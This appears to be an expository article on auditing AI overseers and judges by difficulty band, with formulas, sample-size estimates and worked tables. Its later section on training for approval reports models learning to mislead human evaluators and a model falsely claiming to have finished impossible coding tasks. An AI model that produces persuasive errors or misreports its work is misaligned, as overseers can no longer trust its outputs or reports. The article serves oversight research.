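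But Kordi and colleagues' results may be too pessimistic, because they used only plain fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared training methods on planning problems and found that training on easier problems improved performance on harder ones with every method except plain fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning worked best. Kordi and colleagues also trained only fairly small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, while some models in the earlier study had 70 billion or more.

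### Why standard datasets flatter these methods

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test datasets are too convenient. They tested easy-to-hard training alongside methods that use no labels. For the easy-to-hard method, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, on statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used the probe to judge harder claims, making it an overseer trained only on easy items.

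The first convenience is that truth is often the most noticeable difference between the examples. To remove this convenience, the team took pairs of right and wrong mathematics solutions and added a note to one solution in each pair, chosen at random, that somebody agreed with it. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. With statements about politics, almost every method tracked the speaker's political leaning better than the truth, even with a prompt about factual accuracy.

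Standard datasets also tend to contain similar numbers of right and wrong examples, whereas malicious code, for instance, is rare in practice. Easy-to-hard training has an advantage because it doesn't use the unbalanced data. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe separated malicious commands from safe ones fairly well, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it scored only 0.67.

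Finally, standard datasets contain only questions with definite answers. When the team mixed mathematics with political opinions, the methods were roughly as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. A shorter account of the same work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), adds that one of the methods without labels classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

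The team admits that some of these tests are artificial, and real work rarely mixes arithmetic with political slogans. The team also left out fine-tuning and several other methods. Even so, overseers often face persuasive but irrelevant features, rare failures and questions without clear answers. The team could detect the probes' mistakes only because it had the right answers, and it warns that in real use a method could fail without anyone noticing.

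### Measuring success on a task that nobody can score

Even if easy-to-hard training recovered 100% of the gap, the model would only do as well as one trained on hard labels. In the invented example above, that model still gets 40% of the hard questions wrong. Researchers can calculate the recovered share only when they have an answer key for the hard questions, as Hase and colleagues did.

If the newly trained model is the system under oversight, its improvement is no evidence about whether the overseer can spot its remaining mistakes. If the new model is the overseer, its accuracy on frontier items is still unknown.

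A developer might use the trained model's verdicts as an answer key for another overseer, but the two could share a blind spot, as with any answer key that AI judges write.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the "true task", which a developer wants an AI system to do, from a "training proxy", a related task that is easier to supervise. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A system could become very good at the proxy, but if those tests don't reliably measure honesty, its skill may not carry over to the true task. Measuring directly whether it does would require a way to score the true task.

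The same reasoning applies to an overseer's accuracy curve. A tester can compare the curve with results only up to the hardest items that somebody can score.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways forward. One is to find better oversight methods that would make the true task possible to score. But developers would first need to know how accurate those methods are, which is the original question.

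The other, which they credit to a 2025 essay by Joe Carlsmith, is to develop a theory of generalisation good enough to replace direct measurement. Other sciences do this routinely. Astronomers have never directly measured the temperature at the centre of the Sun, but they can calculate it from physics tested elsewhere.

Researchers could test such a theory only on tasks they can score, so trusting it on other tasks would still be an extrapolation. But that extrapolation would be better supported than extending a fitted curve if the theory explained why overseers fail and correctly predicted failures in many new settings. The theory should also predict where it will stop working.

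Zhou and colleagues' explanation of why judges become stricter is a small example of what this might look like. In their account, judges compare each answer with their own. A tester could use this to predict the rise in false rejections from how often the judge solves the problems itself. But the prediction would probably fail for long proofs, where such comparison is harder.

Bowkis and colleagues propose two kinds of research towards a fuller theory. Researchers could train AI systems on different proxies and see which ones lead to good performance on research problems that have already been solved. They could also study what happens inside models when a skill carries over from one task to another. Testers might eventually be able to use such a theory to predict whether an overseer will guess or be misled at level 7, which they cannot predict from scores at levels 1 to 3.

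## Does sorting the audit by difficulty remove the bias?

A tester can draw hard cases from real work and pay experts to determine the correct answers, instead of extending a curve to those cases. In a difficulty-stratified audit, the tester sorts items into bands by difficulty, measures the overseer's accuracy in each band, and weights each band by its share of real work.

### The procedure

1. Choose a difficulty measure, and the cut-offs between bands, before anyone sees the overseer's verdicts.
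2. Sort the overseer's real workload into the bands, including the items whose answers nobody knows.
3. Draw a random sample from each band.
4. Establish the correct verdict on every sampled item without looking at the overseer's verdict, and spend more per item in the top band.
5. Calculate the overseer's accuracy in each band, multiply it by the band's share of the workload, and add up the results.
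6. Report the top band separately.

Setting the pass threshold and the difficulty cut-offs before the test removes the temptation to adjust them to suit the results. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges could pick the better of two answers. They decided beforehand that a judge would pass only if the lower confidence bound on its success rate was at least 75%. One judge's bound was 74.5%, so they recorded a fail. A tester who set the threshold afterwards might well have chosen 74%, and one who set the cut-offs afterwards could move awkward mistakes into a different difficulty band.

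Random sampling matters more than sorting. If the tester settles every sampled item, the weighted average will be unbiased even if the difficulty measure is worthless, though a poor measure would waste money and put the wrong items in the top band. The measure affects the bias only when some sampled items can't be settled, because the tester then has to assume that they resemble the settled items in the same band.

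The overall accuracy also depends on how the difficulty bands are weighted. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that every test score is an average over the test's mix of difficulty, and recommends weighting the difficulty range evenly when the tester doesn't know which mix matters. An auditor can take the mix from the overseer's workload. In the 1,000-item example, weighting the three bands equally would give an accuracy of 80.7% instead of 89.7%.

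Another result from Usami's team shows why accuracy in the top band should be reported separately. On a set of 485 items, one judge chose the right answer in 773 of 970 comparisons (80%) and passed. But on the items about following precise instructions, it chose correctly in only 58 of 154 comparisons (38%), against 88% on everything else. The judge could declare a tie, which counted as a failure, so 38% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. These groups differ by subject, not difficulty, but an average can hide low accuracy in one difficulty band in the same way.

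### Four ways to measure difficulty

A tester could rate an item's difficulty by how often AI models solve it, how long experts spend on it, how much overseers disagree about it, or how confident the overseer is.

**Solver success rate** is the most common measure of difficulty in research, and Zhou and colleagues used it. It measures how hard a problem is to solve rather than how hard an answer is to check. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved almost all of the easiest mathematics problems in that study, but their accuracy at judging answers to those problems differed by about ten percentage points.

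The measure also depends on which models attempt the items. Sun and colleagues, in their benchmark study, argue against using raw failure rates because an item that strong models fail is harder than one that only weak models fail. They use item response theory instead, with 12 models of widely varying ability for most benchmarks. However, the simple version they use puts the items in the same order as raw failure rates if every model attempts every item equally often.

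A bigger problem is that a success rate requires an answer key, so the tester can't calculate it for the items that matter most. Zhou and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no key. They asked a small model to solve each problem eight times and measured how varied its answers were:

difficulty = −(Σ *pⱼ* log *pⱼ*) / log 8,

where *pⱼ* is the share of the eight attempts that gave answer *j*. The score is 0 if all eight answers are the same, 1/3 if they split evenly between two answers, and 1 if they are all different. Their main findings held up with this measure. But a model that makes the same mistake eight times also scores 0, which puts the problem in the easiest band. The measure is also hard to apply to proofs or reports, where no two answers match word for word.

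A tester can estimate an item's difficulty from how long experts spend on it, even if they never settle it. But *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that tasks that are hard for people can be easy for language models, while models may struggle with mundane human tasks. Time also depends on what the expert notices. A referee may reject one proof within minutes after finding a fatal gap and pass another just as quickly after missing a subtle flaw, so both proofs would look easy by this measure.

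Asking AI models to estimate how difficult items are for humans is cheaper but not very reliable. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models predicted how hard exam questions would be for students. Their predictions clustered towards the easy end and agreed with one another better than with the students' results, so agreement among models doesn't show that their estimates are accurate.

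Several overseers can judge the same item without an answer key, and the tester can treat the items they disagree about as hard. This fails when the overseers make the same mistake, because they then agree and the tester doesn't treat the item as hard. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

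Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two overseers accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes, then

both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose each overseer accepts 20% of wrong outputs. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept the same wrong output 4% of the time, so the second overseer will object to 80% of the first one's false acceptances. With a correlation of 0.3, within the range Gorbett's team measured, both will accept the same wrong output 8.8% of the time, and the second will object to only 56%. The other 44% will look like easy items because both overseers agree on them.

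Better overseers don't solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' mistakes are more strongly correlated when the models are individually accurate and when they come from the same developer. Using models from different families was of limited help in the study by Gorbett and colleagues. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptances only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that rate rose slightly.

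A tester who has an answer key can count mistakes instead of disagreements, but errors in the key can then be counted as the overseer's mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) rated each item's difficulty by how many of 13 AI judges got it wrong, then tested two other judges, an inexpensive one called JEV and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both were 9.6% accurate on the 311 items that at least ten of the 13 got wrong, but many of those items had questionable labels. In one part of the study, a person reviewed 26 items that both judges had supposedly missed and found that the evidence didn't support the label on 24 of them. Sorting items this way can fill the hardest group with answer-key errors, which make the overseer look less accurate than it is.

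The overseer's confidence takes almost no effort to record and can indicate how likely a verdict is to be right. JEV was right on 55% of the items where its confidence was below 60%, and on 98% of those where it was completely confident. But on a test that paired better and worse answers written in different styles, its confident verdicts were wrong 1.5% of the time when the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9% of the time when the worse answer was.

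Confidence was not useful for sorting cases when JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 judged general prose for factual errors without any reference text. They were right 54% to 56% of the time, but their average confidence was 91% to 96%. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a similar pattern for older judges such as GPT-4o, which were usually 90% to 100% confident but much less accurate. In both cases, a tester who sorted by confidence would have put most of the mistakes in the easy band.

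People become more overconfident as questions get harder, a related pattern that psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that people's confidence is only weakly related to their accuracy, so it falls by less than their accuracy does.

Since these measures fail in different ways, a tester could put an item in the top band if it scores as hard on any of them. It would also help to have experts do a full check of a few randomly chosen "easy" items. If they found several mistakes that a less thorough check had missed, the sorting would have failed.

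### One changed fact

The known-answer score in the 1,000-item example was 94.3%, above the true 89.7%, because only five of the 605 checkable items were hard. Suppose that, within each band, the overseer is as accurate on the checkable items as on the others. It then gets three of the five hard ones right, and weighting the bands gives

0.6 × 97% + 0.3 × 85% + 0.1 × 60% = 89.7%.

The bias is gone. Suppose instead that the overseer is still right on only 60 of all 100 hard items, but got four of the five checkable ones right. The tester would measure 80% accuracy in the hard band and 91.7% overall.

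| | Truth | Audit, 3 of 5 right | Audit, 4 of 5 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on hard items | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy | 89.7% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Expected mistakes on 100 hard items | 40 | 40 | 20 |

The overall figure is still better than the unweighted score, which would be about 94.5% here. But a developer would expect half as many mistakes on hard items as the overseer makes.

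This could happen through selection by correctness, if experts could settle 4 of the 60 hard items that the overseer got right (6.7%) but only 1 of the 40 that it got wrong (2.5%). It could also happen by luck, since an overseer that is 60% accurate will get at least four right in a random sample of five about a third of the time. The tester can't tell from the five verdicts which of these happened.

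### How many hard items are enough?

Four correct verdicts out of five give a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 99%, which hardly rules anything out. To measure an accuracy of 60% to within five points, the tester needs about

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 370 items.

Measuring the overseer's accuracy on hard items to within ten points takes about 92 items, and measuring it to within five points takes about 370. These figures assume a random sample in which every item can be settled. If a tenth of the work is hard and experts can check only 5% of the hard items, the tester would have to go through about 74,000 pieces of work to find 370 usable ones. If experts settle the overseer's correct verdicts more often than its mistakes, the resulting estimate will be fairly precise but too high.

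Measuring the false-acceptance rate requires an even larger sample, because only wrong outputs can be falsely accepted. If a quarter of the hard outputs are wrong, getting 370 wrong ones requires a sample of nearly 1,500 hard outputs.

The time needed to settle the audit's items depends on the kind of work. The agent runs in *OSReward* took about 47 minutes each, and at that rate 370 items would take 290 hours. First Proof's referees may have needed roughly a day and a half per item, and at that rate 370 items would take 555 working days. A developer might reasonably put in 290 hours every few months, but few would put in 555 working days on one overseer.

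The best way to divide a limited budget among the bands depends on what the developer wants to estimate. If all items cost the same to settle, the standard rule in survey sampling is to sample each band in proportion to its share of the work multiplied by the standard deviation of its verdicts. To estimate overall accuracy as precisely as possible, the developer would put 40% of the sample in the easy band, 41% in the medium band and 19% in the hard band. To estimate total harm, when a mistake does 1, 5 or 50 units of harm in the three bands respectively, as in the earlier example, the same rule puts 79% of the sample in the hard band and 3% in the easy one.

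If hard items take much more work to settle, the rule assigns fewer of them. This is sensible for estimating an average, but it leaves too few items in the band the audit was meant to examine. The tester should therefore set a minimum number for the hardest band before dividing up the rest.

### Using the results to correct other scores

The correction that Lee and colleagues recommend for AI judges also depends on the overseer's error rates. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening. Let *θ* be the share of the system's outputs that are right and *p* the share that the overseer passes. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the overseer passes a right output and *q*₀ the chance that it rejects a wrong one. The outputs it passes are the right ones it recognises plus the wrong ones it misses:

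*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀).

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

The values of *q*₀ and *q*₁ come from calibration items for which people have supplied the correct verdicts. The same values have to hold for the new outputs.

Suppose an overseer passes 80% of a system's outputs and *q*₁ is 0.90. If *q*₀ is 0.95, the correction gives 0.75/0.85, or 88%. If *q*₀ is 0.70, it gives 0.50/0.60, or 83%. So a developer who measured *q*₀ as 0.95 on easy calibration items, when it was actually 0.70 on the new outputs, would overrate the system by about five points.

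The number of wrong outputs that the overseer passes changes far more than that. With a *q*₀ of 0.95, about 12 of every 100 outputs are wrong, and the overseer passes an average of 0.6 wrong ones. With a *q*₀ of 0.70, about 17 are wrong and it passes five, more than eight times as many.

More calibration items of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval around the biased estimate until it excluded the true value. With 100 right and 100 wrong calibration items, and a very large number of new outputs, the 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 88% runs from about 82% to 94%, which includes the true 83%. With 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong items, it runs from about 86% to 90% and no longer includes 83%.

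When some other factor affects the judge's error rates, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the rates separately within groups, such as short and long responses, correcting each group's results, and then combining them. Difficulty bands could serve as the groups. The tester would need enough right and wrong items with known verdicts in every band, and these are scarcest in the hardest band.

The same paper includes a formula for dividing calibration items between right and wrong outputs. With *p* = 0.80, *q*₁ = 0.90 and *q*₀ = 0.70, about 30 of every 100 calibration items would be wrong outputs. That split suits a developer who wants to know how often the system is right. A developer worried about false acceptances would want more wrong outputs.

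Sometimes it is better to skip the overseer and estimate the system's accuracy from the human verdicts alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than the human-only one.

Difficulty bands also can't help when the error rates depend on which model wrote the answer. Fiedler compared two models on the same biology questions, where Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. With one set of error rates for both models, the correction put Gemma 3 about 33 points behind, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. Sorting the questions by difficulty would have produced the same bands for both models. Another method, calibrated on each model's own answers, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

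In biology, the judge was visibly worse at marking one model than the other, which was a clear warning. The mathematics results had no such warning, because the judge's quality didn't differ significantly between the models. The two models were almost equally accurate in mathematics, but the correction still put Gemma 3 about nine points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

### When nobody can settle the top band

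If none of the hard items in the example were checkable, the tester could still give a range for overall accuracy. The easy and medium bands contribute 83.7 percentage points and the hard band contributes between 0 and 10, so overall accuracy is between 83.7% and 93.7%. Accuracy on the hard band could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

In their benchmark study, Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty that contains no test items, rerunning the test will never reveal the improvement. The same must be true if an overseer gets worse within such a range. Sun and colleagues propose filling these gaps by rewriting existing items to be harder or easier, but this works only if someone can establish the correct answers to the rewritten items.

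Planted errors could provide some evidence about this band, provided that they are as hard to catch as natural ones. Another option is to look for contradictions, which Gorbett and colleagues use to detect mistakes without an answer key:

1. The tester writes pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "40 is less than 50" and "40 is greater than 50".
2. The overseer judges each claim separately.
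3. If it accepts both, it must have accepted a false claim, and the tester can count this without knowing which claim is false.

If an overseer judges 100 pairs and accepts both claims in six, it has accepted at least 6% of the false claims. The true rate may be higher, because in other pairs it may have accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. The verdicts alone don't distinguish those pairs from ones the overseer judged correctly.

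Gorbett's team applied the test to pairs of overseers and counted the cases in which both overseers accepted both claims. After the team adjusted for a tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the shared false acceptances in the models' written verdicts. The share was as low as 5% for overseers that read the models' internal activity. Many of these overseers had learned to answer the paired claims consistently, so when they were wrong, they were usually wrong about both.

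The method could be adapted to some frontier items. A tester might ask an overseer whether a lemma holds for every number and, separately, whether it fails for some number. If the overseer often said yes to both, the developer would have good reason to distrust it, but never doing so would show only that it was consistent.

### Outputs trained to win approval

A developer could establish the correct answer to every sampled item and still be misled if the next model makes different mistakes. Training a model for reviewers' approval tends to cause this, because it removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves those they overlook.

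Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes, all within one difficulty band. Reviewers catch 90% of the 80 obvious mistakes and 10% of the 20 subtle ones. Suppose also that training removes each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous mistakes | 80 | 8 |
| Subtle mistakes | 20 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 26 |
| Caught by reviewers | 74 | 9 |
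| Missed by reviewers | 26 | 17 |

The system has improved, and the reviewers miss fewer mistakes than before. But their catch rate has dropped from 74% to 35%, although neither the reviewers nor the tasks have changed. A developer who still assumed the old rate would see nine mistakes caught and estimate that about three had been missed, when the true number is 17.

A difficulty label based on the task would not reveal this drop, because training doesn't change the tasks. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar drop on a fixed set of problems when they changed only the model that wrote the answers.

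Training can also add persuasive mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared models trained on an imperfect reward with models rewarded only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Human evaluators' false acceptance rate rose much more with the imperfect reward. When the reward depended only on correctness, evaluators of the programs became better calibrated, and evaluators of the written answers often chose "unsure" because the explanations weren't convincing. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused much of the increase in false acceptances. However, the models are now old, and the tasks had known answers.

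Bowkis and colleagues expect continued training to make the surviving errors increasingly hard to spot, and they expect AI systems to produce so much research that reviewers will have to rush. They acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, such as GPT-5.5's false claims, in 29% of attempts, to have finished impossible coding tasks. Their concern is later systems and work that is harder to verify.

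The best available response is to repeat the audit for every new model, using that model's own outputs. Developers could also keep one group of reviewers out of training, so that the model never learns what those reviewers miss. This would help only if they notice different mistakes than the reviewers whose ratings were used in training do.

An audit of individual outputs can also miss a mistake in how they are combined. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each with evidence that the next AI system is not scheming, that all rely on the same unproven assumption. If each paper independently had a 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten were would be about one in ten million. But if all ten are misleading whenever the shared assumption is false, and it has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are misleading is 20%. An overseer could judge every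 paper correctly individually and still approve a badly overconfident conclusion.

### What the audit should report

A tester might publish the results below instead of a single score. They are for the overseer from the 1,000-item example, tested on a fresh random sample of 100 items from each band.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of real work | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Items sampled | 100 | 100 | 100 |
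| Items settled | 100 | 96 | 60 |
| Wrong outputs passed | 1 of 10 | 8 of 24 | 14 of 30 |
| Right outputs rejected | 2 of 90 | 6 of 72 | 4 of 30 |
| Accuracy on settled items | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| Accuracy if every unsettled verdict is wrong or right | 97% | 82% to 86% | 42% to 82% |

Weighting the settled items gives an overall accuracy of 90.8%. Without any assumption about the unsettled items, overall accuracy on the sample is between 87.0% and 92.2%. The true accuracy of 60% on hard items falls within the range in the last row, although accuracy on the settled hard items alone is 70%. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 81% for the 60 settled hard items.

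The tester should also state how the items were sorted, who settled them, whether they had seen the overseer's verdicts, which model wrote the outputs, and why some items were left unsettled. If experts ran out of time on the longest items, the overseer may be about as accurate on the unsettled items as on other long ones. It could be much less accurate on them if the experts disagreed about whether a flaw was real.

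If developers will use the error rates to correct other scores, Fiedler recommends publishing *q*₀, *q*₁ and *J* with confidence intervals. When these values look poor, he recommends making a weaker claim instead of picking the correction that gives the most favourable answer. In this table, the overseer passed 14 of the 30 hard outputs that experts found to be wrong. To learn more, a developer should probably spend the next part of the budget on the 40 unsettled hard items, since another hundred easy ones would barely change any decision.
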